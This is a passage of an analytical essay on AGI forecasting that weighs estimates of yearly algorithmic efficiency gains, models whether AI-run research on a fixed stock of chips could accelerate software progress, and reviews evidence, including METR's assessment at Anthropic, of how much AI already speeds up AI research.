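A simpler method is to fix a level of performance, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and see how fast that minimum falls. The post's 1.6x probably comes from an early study of this kind, Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), although charlieoneill credits only unnamed "scaling-law papers". The study found that by 2019, matching the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute than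 it had in 2012. The compute needed halved every 16 months, which is a 1.68x improvement a year. Dario Amodei has attributed the 1.68x figure to a 2020 paper by his team, in a passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). In 2025 he guessed that the rate had since risen to about 4x a year.

If this is the source, the post misdescribes it. The figure measures accuracy in recognising images, not loss in predicting text, and it ends in 2019. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) fitted a scaling law with a time term and estimated that the compute needed for image recognition halves every 9 months, a fall of about 2.5x a year, though the interval of 3.6 to 25 months includes the older result. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the estimate also depends on the performance threshold chosen. Early models can reach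 an easy threshold with a little more compute, which makes better algorithms look unimportant. If the threshold is hard, algorithms seem to explain almost all the progress, because early models might never have reached it at any affordable scale.

The highest estimates come from applying the same method to recent language models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, covers models released between March 2023 and September 2025. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each threshold on the index (5, 10, 15 and so on), the author selected the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. Across these lines, the compute needed fell by a median of 16x a year. An average weighted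 by the author's judgement came to 57x, rounded up to 60x in the title. After considering other studies, the author settled on 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

Estimates for individual thresholds ranged from 2x to 30,000x a year. The 30,000x estimate comes from a threshold that Grok 3 reached first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about a week later with far less compute. That gap reflects Grok 3's inefficiency much more than anything researchers learned that week. A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model were producing the whole result, but withdrew the claim because the weighted average without them is still 44x and the median stays at 16x. The critic still thought the method overstates progress, since developers are more likely to have trained newer models towards the benchmarks,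 but also considered 3x a year too low for this kind of progress.

### Retraining old and new methods side by side

Nobody trained a model with the methods of 2012 and the compute of 2023, so past models can't show what that combination would have achieved. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, approached the question by training small language models with old and new methods under the same conditions. They started with the LSTM, a network design that was replaced from 2017 by the Transformer, the basis of today's language models.

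Most of the individual changes tested gave a gain of less than 2x. Together, they gave a 7.9x gain over the LSTM, less than the 21.7x predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding other researchers' estimates for untested improvements, such as better data, brings the total to about 76x, compared with roughly 22,000x for 2012 to 2023 in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain when they varied the amount of compute. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9x at an easy loss threshold and 29x at a harder one that took more compute. Extrapolated to 2023 training runs, the advantage is 352x. Changing how developers divide compute between model size and training text also matters more at large scale. The older "Kaplan" rule put too much compute into size, which wasted little while models were small. The "Chinchilla" rule of 2022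 corrected this, for a gain of 3.7x. The remaining improvements multiply to only 2.6x.

The total efficiency gain is about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year, and two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. They still account for most of it if the measured difference in slope between LSTMs and Transformers is off by 25% in either direction, but the total is sensitive to such errors. The largest model had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figure extrapolates at least four orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that the LSTM might have scaled better with years of tuning like Transformers have had.

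### Catching up is easier than leading

Part of the disagreement arises because algorithmic progress can be measured in two ways. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) distinguishes how much less compute 2024 algorithms need to match 2020 results from how much more compute 2020 algorithms would have needed to match 2024 results. The two measures are equal if a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but otherwise they can differ greatly. MIRI's 16x to 60x is a measure of the first kind, since it concerns matching a known capability. AGI forecasts depend instead on how fast better algorithms advance the most capable models, because nobody has reached AGI yet.

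Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, gives developers who are catching up an advantage that the leader lacks. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The efficiency gain looks enormous because the usual accounts count only the compute used to train the small model, not the compute used to train its teacher. Ho and colleagues therefore left models they knew to be distilled out of their main estimate in 2025. MIRI included them, which is reasonable for a measure of how quickly a capability spreads. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) similarly finds in its data that better techniques matter mostly for smaller, cheaper models and much less for advancing the frontier. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that catching up could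 also become harder if leading companies keep their discoveries secret.

Better data probably explains much of the rest. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency had improved 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. Much of the work in between went into filtering text, paying experts to write it and generating it with other models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of computing instead of about $43,000. The post attributes 6x of this 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware, 8x to better data, 5x to better learning algorithms and 2.5x to using the chips more efficiently. Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is 100x in seven years, or 1.9x a year. The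 breakdown is a guess by one person who claims no expertise, but the total cost is a fact, and any estimate for small models has to be consistent with it.

Some sources treat the fall in compute needed to run a model as confirmation of estimates of how fast the compute needed to train one falls. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools estimates from training and from running models because they agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* had already argued that such agreement is a coincidence, since distillation explains most of the fall in compute needed to run models. If so, including the estimates from running models makes the pooled result look more certain than it is.

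Improvements made after pretraining, by contrast, raise the estimates. Epoch AI credits the first reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering, with a gain of roughly 10x on science and mathematics tests. Companies publish too little about the compute they use at this stage to establish a yearly trend. Some of the gain also comes from using more compute on each answer, which a measure of training compute misses. Allowing for all this, Epoch AI's overview gives an informed guess that the compute needed falls about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. No good measurement of this rate exists, and 3x is well inside that interval.

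### Do the gains depend on growing compute?

Erdil objects that researchers need compute to discover better algorithms, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker turned this objection into a model. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Revisiting algorithmic progress* wrote that "'algorithmic' is just 'compute' in a trenchcoat". On this view, ideas are plentiful, and only compute-intensive trial and error shows which work.

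The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that efficiency gains also depend on growth in the size of training runs, and would do so even if discovering new algorithms took no compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates this with a method that gives a 2x gain in a run of 10^15 operations and a 1,000x gain in one of 10^25. A developer who adopts the method and then keeps enlarging the runs will record rising efficiency every year without inventing anything more. In Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year when compute grows 4.1x a year. If the same relationship held while compute grew only 1.5x a year, the advantage would grow by about 15% a year, and with constant compute it would not grow.

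When the baseline is an ordinary Transformer instead of an LSTM, the same sequence of models shows a constant 2x advantage and no yearly progress. If the reference calculation's gap to AGI is 4 orders of magnitude with early-2020s algorithms, the gains from extra compute already include the Transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs. Counting that advantage again as algorithmic progress would make AGI look too close.

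Forecasters usually multiply algorithmic quality by training compute, which implies that a sudden leap in algorithms always produces an equal leap in capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, a laboratory that made ten years of discoveries in a month would have to wait for larger training runs before it saw most of the benefit.

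The main reply is that this evidence covers only part of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues stop at 2023 and test neither better data nor the training that follows pretraining. Epoch AI observes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than gains that depend on scale. Even the older record is ambiguous. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which the benefit of scale itself changes, and these fitted the data almost as well as the one it chose. Somebody might also find a method that gives large gains at today's scale, but since researchers have every incentive to look for one, its absence so far counts for something. (Whether AI systems could find it is a matter for the second pivot.)

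The objection therefore gives more reason to doubt that past rates will continue than to think progress would stop without more chips. If growth in compute slowed sharply, it would be reasonable to expect a yearly gain well below 3x from pretraining methods, while data and later stages of training might keep improving for some time.

### What the rate does to the date

The table repeats the reference calculation for a gap of 4 orders of magnitude. In the first column of results, compute grows 5x a year, the rate that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives for the largest models. In the other two, it grows 1.5x a year, to represent a limit on chip production.

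| Yearly algorithmic gain | Years if compute grows 5x | Years if compute grows 1.5x and algorithms keep their pace | Years if compute grows 1.5x and algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x (the post) | 4.4 | 10.5 | 17.6 |
| 3x (language models to 2023) | 3.4 | 6.1 | 13.5 |
| 6x (capability scale) | 2.7 | 4.2 | 10.7 |
| 16x (catching up) | 2.1 | 2.9 | 8.3 |

If compute keeps growing at 5x a year, the disagreement over algorithmic progress changes the forecast date by little more than two years. Replacing the post's figure with 3x a year brings the date forward by only one year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows 10x a year, which it calls conservative. At that rate, the gap closes in four years.

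The rate matters much more once compute growth slows. In the third column, the crossing takes from three years to more than ten. The 16x row is the least plausible because it measures how quickly others catch up, and they would not keep that pace with no leader to learn from. Without that row, the range is still 4 to 10 years if algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute, and 11 to 18 if it does.

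### An experiment that would narrow the range

A lab with enough compute could repeat the side-by-side comparison with modern methods and much larger models. It would train models using the recipes of 2020, 2023 and 2026 at, for example, 10^19, 10^21 and 10^23 operations, once with each period's own data and once with the same data for all. It would test them on problems that none of the developers had seen, and include the compute used for any teacher model in the total. If the newest recipe saved the same proportion of compute at every size, its gains would still hold if hardware growth slowed. If the proportion saved grew with size, much of the past trend would depend on larger runs. Comparing the results with different data and the same data would show how much of the gain came from algorithms.

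This would not measure how much compute it takes to discover a new method. For that, Epoch AI suggests looking at how progress changes when researchers are short of compute.

How quickly later models catch up is easier to check. In late 2025, MIRI's author and the critic in the comments both forecast how much compute it would take, by 29 September 2026, to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was trained with about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. MIRI's author expected a 20-fold reduction and the critic about 13-fold. That date has passed, so anyone with compute estimates for this year's small models can score both forecasts, provided they use the index as it stood in 2025. Because the two forecasts are so close, the result is more likely to show whether the compute needed falls more than 10-fold a year than which forecast was right.

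## Software-only self-improvement: the condition for acceleration

If hardware growth slows, further progress has to come from research into better algorithms, done on the chips that companies already own. The second pivot is whether AI could do that research itself, fast enough for progress to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. If it could, a shortage of chips or money would delay AGI much less.

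Software-only self-improvement is a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, the research yields better algorithms, and those algorithms yield better AI. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of an AI researcher, and they let a training run of the same size produce a more capable one. But ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that progress could slow down even after AI took over all AI research, if each improvement made the next one hard enough. An "intelligence explosion" therefore need not follow once machines can design better machines, although the mathematician I. J. Good thought in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would.

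### Returns to research

The outcome depends on r, the return to research effort. It is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, meaning all the research done so far. (Software has doubled when half the compute is enough for the same performance.)

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips and takes 12 months to double the total research ever done. If r is 2, software doubles twice in that time, so the same chips now do four times as much research per month. Doubling the total again requires twice as much work, but at four times the speed it takes 6 months. If r is 0.5, software improves by a factor of 1.4, and twice the work at 1.4 times the speed takes 17 months.

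| r | Software gain per doubling of cumulative research | Months taken by successive doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4x | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 |
| 1 | 2x | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.5 | 1.4x | 12, 17, 24, 34 |

Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. With an r of 2, the intervals never add up to more than 24 months, so the arithmetic implies infinite improvement within two years, though real software would reach some limit first.

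Economists usually write the same idea as an equation for the speed of improvement:

yearly improvement in software = θ × A^φ × (research effort)^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and θ is a constant. The exponent φ shows whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. In this notation, r = λ/(1 − φ). With a constant number of human researchers, growth accelerates only if φ is above 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites evidence that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and says that studies of software also find no acceleration without AI's help. When AI does the research, however, effort grows along with A, and the condition becomes φ + λ > 1, or r > 1, which is much easier to meet.

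The condition for acceleration assumes that AI replaces researchers completely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models the period before that, when some research tasks still need a human. During this period, better technology helps by getting more AI research out of each chip and by reducing the set of tasks only humans can do. The tasks complement one another, so speeding up the automated ones helps less and less while humans still do the rest. If AI agents could write and run any experiment but couldn't tell which were promising, the supply of good human judgement would limit the pace.

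### What r might be

Tom Davidson's 2023 report supplied the gap in the reference calculation. He and Daniel Eth have since argued that software could improve itself in this way. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note he labels as rough, Davidson calls the returns "comfortably good enough" for acceleration if compute imposes no hard limit. Whitfill and Wu are more cautious in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They cite a 2024 survey by Erdil and two colleagues, which found that r could be above 1, but the evidence was imperfect and varied by field.

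Figures in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* show how much the proviso about compute matters. Converted into yearly multiples, they are 3.0 for software improvement, 2.3 for the number of researchers and 3.7 for research compute. If researchers were the only input, r would be about 1.3 (the logarithm of 3.0 divided by that of 2.3), well above the threshold. But compute was growing too, and the post gives it about two thirds of the weight in research and labour one third. Dividing by the weighted growth of both inputs instead lowers r to about 0.96.

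Even 0.96 overstates the return if the stock of chips is fixed, because only labour would then grow. With a one-third weight on labour, the effective return falls to a third of that, or about 0.3. The same record of progress can therefore support acceleration or rule it out, depending on how much compute contributed to it.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15% more productive. It roughly estimates the gain at 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and the figure seems to be rising. The estimate depends on the accuracy of speed-ups reported from inside the AI companies.

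### When experiments run short

Experiments require compute. Whether a much larger AI workforce could make up for a fixed supply of it depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers doesn't help without more compute for experiments. At any value below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits research output. Above 1, enough labour can compensate for any shortage of compute.

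The standard formula for this is

speed of progress = [α × compute^ρ + (1 − α) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where α is the weight of compute and the elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ). Forethought sets α at one half and today's compute, labour and speed all at 1. Suppose labour then grows a hundredfold while compute stays the same. For an elasticity of about 0.7, ρ is −0.4. The labour term shrinks to 100^−0.4, or 0.16, its average with compute's 1 is 0.58, and raising that to the power of −2.5 gives a speed of 3.9. With unlimited labour the term vanishes altogether and the speed reaches its ceiling of 0.5^−2.5, or 5.7. For an elasticity of exactly 1, the speed is simply the square root of labour, so a hundredfold workforce makes progress ten times as fast, and there is no ceiling.

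| Research labour, with compute fixed | Elasticity 0.7 | Elasticity 0.83 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 2.4x | 2.8x | 3.2x | 4.3x |
| 100x | 3.9x | 6.0x | 10x | 30x |
| 1,000x | 4.9x | 10x | 32x | 266x |
| 1,000,000x | 5.6x | 24x | 1,000x | 250,000x |
| Unlimited | 5.7x | 32x | No ceiling | No ceiling |

One estimate of the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. Epoch AI used it to argue that software self-improvement would die out before making software ten times as efficient. The table gives only the initial speed of progress, before ideas get harder to find. Once progress is near its ceiling, extra AI researchers can no longer make up for ideas getting harder to find, so progress slows.

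Whitfill and Wu derive the exact conditions for explosive growth. If the elasticity is above 1, φ + λ must exceed 1, as before. If it is exactly 1, λ counts only in proportion to labour's weight. If it is below 1, φ alone must exceed 1, in which case human researchers could have produced explosive growth without any AI. They consider such a high φ fairly implausible, so an elasticity below 1 would rule out unlimited acceleration, though not a temporary speed-up of the size the table shows.

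The ceiling also depends heavily on α, which Forethought sets at one half for convenience. For an elasticity of 0.7, the ceiling is only 2.8 if compute gets two thirds of the weight, as in the estimates of r above, but 16 if compute gets one third.

### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity at AI companies instead of using estimates from manufacturing. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If labs respond by shifting strongly towards compute, then compute and researchers are good substitutes. On this measure the elasticity is 2.6, which would mean that compute is not a bottleneck.

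Their alternative version assumes that research needs experiments close in size to the largest models. A lab that uses ten times as much compute to train its best model must also use ten times as much for each experiment. Whitfill and Wu therefore count experiments as research compute divided by training compute. In this version, the estimated elasticity is −0.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the model doesn't allow negative values. Progress would stall without more experiments, however many AI researchers the lab employed.

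Both versions start from the fact that labs spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. One measures compute in single operations. Their price fell relative to wages, so labs appear to have switched to the cheaper input. The other measures compute in near-frontier experiments. Their price rose faster than wages and labs kept paying it, which suggests they had no substitute. More observations of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement, because it is about which unit to use.

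Neither estimate is reliable. The 2.6 drops to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently, which puts it below the critical value of 1, though not by a statistically clear margin. The near-frontier estimate stays near zero in all of their checks, but its problem is more serious because they have no data on research compute. They assume it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which partly accounts for the excellent fit (98% of the variation explained).

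Adding the size of training runs to the equation completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right input. This is one point in favour of the version with near-frontier experiments.

### Could research get round the limit?

Forethought argues that an elasticity taken from manufacturing is too pessimistic for AI research. In factory studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by a factor of about two, whereas self-improving software would change it by several orders of magnitude. These studies also count workers without allowing for them getting smarter. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a lab whose researchers were all as good as its best one would progress six times as fast as a lab of median researchers. Elasticity estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise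 around a new mix of inputs, and AI researchers might be able to reorganise in weeks.

The most important argument here is that experiments can come to need less compute. If algorithms get twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips, so compute is no longer a fixed input. On the figures used for r above, the effective return would go back up from about 0.3 to about 0.96, which is too close to 1 for existing data to show whether it is above or below 1.

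More efficient algorithms speed up research only if experiments at a fixed level of capability remain informative. If researchers need experiments near the frontier, a more efficient algorithm doesn't help, because it improves the largest models just as much as the experiments. Forethought replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. It adds that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute for a decade, so fewer near-frontier experiments are possible, but algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

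That is a good argument against an elasticity of zero but a weaker one against 0.7, since the number of researchers grew strongly over the same decade and could have made up for some of the lost experiments. The leading labs also took a growing share of the world's chips, so their number of experiments probably fell less than the world's.

Forethought concludes that the elasticity most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. It says that differences within this range matter little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. They seem to matter earlier, since in the table a thousandfold workforce speeds progress up 32 times at one end of the range and 10 times at the other. Forethought also prefers this range largely because it judges a ceiling below 10 implausible, a view based partly on conversations with AI researchers. Overall, it estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute would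 grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. That interval seems about as wide as the evidence warrants, and much of the case for AGI in the 2020s depends on where the true probability falls within it.

### Past breakthroughs and the supply of data

Erdil objects that innovations take a lot of compute to discover. In support of this, charlieoneill claims, without citing a source, that attention (the central mechanism of the Transformer), training on human feedback, and routing each piece of text to specialised parts of a network took between 1,000 and 100,000 GPU-days of trial and error each.

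If those figures are right, they don't show that compute is scarce now. A GPU-day is one chip running for a day, and Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips, could in principle supply 100,000 GPU-days in less than two hours. An AI workforce with access to a site of that size could repeat the search behind attention many times a day. Erdil's argument also depends on the claim that the compute required for a breakthrough keeps growing with the size of the largest models. His own experience and the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that it does, but Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on this same assumption, so the historical examples add little independent support.

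Training data could also run short. The post cites a forecast by Villalobos and colleagues that developers will use up the stock of high-quality text this decade. More AI researchers couldn't produce another internet's worth of human text, so better algorithms might stop yielding better models, which would break the loop.

The evidence against this is fairly strong for text. The 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues found that most algorithmic progress makes a given amount of data go further, so the loop itself would relieve the data shortage. 80,000 Hours says that training models on their own checked solutions has already largely removed the shortage.

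Checked solutions exist mainly where checking is quick, as in mathematics and programming. Nobody can verify within minutes whether an AI's advice on running a company was good. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accordingly separates narrow capabilities, such as optimising code for AI research, from the broad capabilities that most of the economy uses, and allows that only the narrow ones might accelerate. If AGI means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work, such an acceleration could produce AI systems that excel at AI research some years before AGI. The most important shortage may therefore be of data about slow, messy work, which companies can gather only as fast as the work happens.

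### What a speed-up would do to the date

Suppose AI takes over AI research when 2 of the reference calculation's 4 orders of magnitude remain. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year and algorithms keep improving threefold, closing the remaining gap takes 20 months. If algorithmic progress suddenly became 5.7 times as fast, the ceiling for an elasticity of 0.7, it would take 7 months. That is a little over a year sooner, even under the assumption behind Epoch AI's argument that self-improvement would fizzle out.

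The time saved is larger when hardware spending is flat. Compute then grows only 1.4-fold a year, and the second half takes a little over three years at the normal pace of algorithmic progress and about eight months at the faster pace. In the harsher case that Whitfill and colleagues describe, where algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, the second half takes about eight years. Self-improving software would have the most time to save in that case, but additional AI researchers are also likely to help least when progress tracks compute that closely.

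Forecasters can only guess how capable an AI must be to replace the researchers at a leading lab. If it must already be close to AGI, the feedback loop would start too late to bring AGI forward by much. The loop would then have much more influence on how quickly superintelligence follows AGI than on when AGI arrives.

### The bet on training time

charlieoneill's bet for this pivot concerns how long training runs take. If the fastest models trained in mid-2027 need a quarter of the time of equally large runs eighteen months earlier, software-only acceleration is supposedly real. The chips must not have moved to a manufacturing process below four nanometres, a condition meant to exclude gains from better hardware.

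A reader objected in the comments that larger clusters alone could produce this result, and the growth in training compute supports the objection. Excluding the effect of longer runs, training compute has grown about 3.6-fold a year because developers use more computing power at once. At that rate it grows almost 7-fold in eighteen months, so a run of unchanged size would take about a seventh of the time. The condition about manufacturing doesn't prevent this, because a developer can use more chips.

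If "equally large" means using the same number of operations, the bet also misses most of the progress it is meant to detect. An algorithm that reaches the same performance with half the operations would not change the result, and only software that gets more work out of each chip would count. If it means equally capable, the threshold is too low. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, and attributes the fall to algorithms. That is 2.5-fold a year, or slightly more than fourfold in eighteen months, so the trend of the past seven years would be enough to win the bet without any acceleration.

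### Progress on a fixed experiment budget

A better test would hold experimental compute constant and see whether progress speeds up anyway. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* suggests giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets, and Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials. An AI company could give each team the same training recipe and three months to reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed score on unseen problems. It would randomly vary each team's compute budget for experiments and the number of AI agents working for it. Afterwards, the company would retrain the winning recipes at a much larger scale to find out whether gains from small experiments carry over.

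A wide range of team sizes makes it easier to distinguish an elasticity of 0.7 from one of 1. According to the table, ten times as much research labour speeds progress up 2.4 times at the lower elasticity and 3.2 times at the higher, a difference that random variation among a few dozen projects would easily hide. With a hundred times as much labour, the figures are 3.9 and 10, and a trial of reasonable size could detect that difference. Few labs could have varied human staff that much, but with AI agents they only need to pay for the chips the agents run on.

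Repeating the trial every six months with newer agents, but the same starting recipe and experiment budget, would show how much research gains from better models. A separate series, in which each round starts from the previous round's winning recipe, would include the effect of ideas getting harder to find. If the gains in that series kept growing while the chips for both agents and experiments stayed fixed, self-improvement would be accelerating through software alone. Steady or shrinking gains would mean there was no sign yet of an effective r above 1, even if the agents' work looked impressive.

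Outsiders would need the companies to publish more than they do now. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* recommends that they report the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency inside the labs, the split of research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI agents, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. Whitfill and Wu assume in both of their estimates that research always uses a third as much compute as training. The split of spending alone would replace that assumption with data.

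## How much AI already speeds up AI research

No AI company has published a trial like that, so estimates of the present speed-up factor, usually called uplift, rest on weaker evidence. Some estimates measure the uplift on a single programming task, others over a researcher's whole working day, and others in the progress of a company's models. It matters which, because a large gain in the first can shrink to a small one in the last. Programming is only part of research, and models also improve because they get more computing power.

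### Experiments on programmers

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, ran the best-known experiment in early 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The programmers supplied 246 tasks from their own projects, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether to allow AI tools. The programmers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed they had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

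The slowdown is out of date because the tools have changed so much since. It also came from a small group of people who knew their code so well that they had little to gain from help. Their error in self-assessment is harder to dismiss, because they were experts judging their own work shortly after doing it, and they got the direction of the effect wrong. AI companies rely heavily on asking their staff how much AI speeds up their work.

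According to Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, METR had trouble repeating the experiment with newer tools because many developers now refuse to work without AI, even for a control group. Developers also work differently when they use AI, so the time spent on one task no longer captures the effect. METR believes the tools have become more helpful but says this design can't measure by how much. The refusals probably make the measured gain too small, because the developers who benefit most have the strongest reason to decline to take part. Bowley adds that individual tasks in open-source projects were always a narrow sample of software work, most of which happens in teams.

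### What the companies count

Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude, its family of models, had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. This figure is easy to collect, but it doesn't measure how much time Claude saved. People may have spent the day checking Claude's code, or Claude may have written code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write.

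The company also reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026), METR's Thomas Kwa argued that this implies coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as planning an experiment. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could at most double their code output, because the other work would then fill the whole day. An eightfold increase therefore means that researchers are using code in place of other work. If the two kinds of work substitute for each other with an elasticity of 1, eight times the code makes the researcher about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of 8).

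The weak point is the assumption that the extra code is worth having. One reader of Kwa's post replied that making code easier to produce lets a team test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often. Kwa says some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, presented in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, tracks research work instead of code. It rates tasks by how much of the work Claude does. The share that Claude "leads", with humans supervising, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they should be treated with caution. The share also doesn't directly measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, and Claude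 would have to do half the work to double the speed. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also assists with work that it doesn't lead.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by METR's Tom Cunningham and colleagues, also uses company figures of this kind to estimate that the productivity of AI research rises 9% per index point. At that rate, productivity doubles every eight points, but self-sustaining acceleration would require a doubling every five.

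### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), dated 5 November. According to Mother Jones, four researchers worked on it inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. Their work was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

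According to a list quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the team could examine data including benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and later training, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

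METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the models' AECI scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

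That interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes a single method of analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Adding models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4x. According to Bot Mutiny, METR has two possible explanations for the lower figure. The scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

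METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI, but it calls this a guess and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. The team had expected diminishing returns to hold progress back, so a clear acceleration would require some other input to grow strongly. AI assistance did, which makes it a strong candidate but doesn't prove that it was the cause.

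Employees told the team that AI mostly assists researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions. Bot Mutiny says that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". METR saw no sign that algorithms, data or compute for training and experiments would run short within 12 months. However, its understanding of these limits changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in its current view.

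### Why a twelvefold gain could mean a doubling

Informal polls at Anthropic gave far higher numbers. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff with access to the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers these polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into answering them. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research on how badly people answer such questions.

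Even so, a twelvefold gain for each employee can translate into a doubling for the company under Forethought's formula for combining research labour with compute. The table gives labour and compute equal weight, keeps the compute for experiments fixed and uses elasticities from 0.7 to 1. It then applies the faster algorithmic progress to the reference calculation, where algorithms account for 0.48 of the 1.18 orders of magnitude by which effective compute grows each year.

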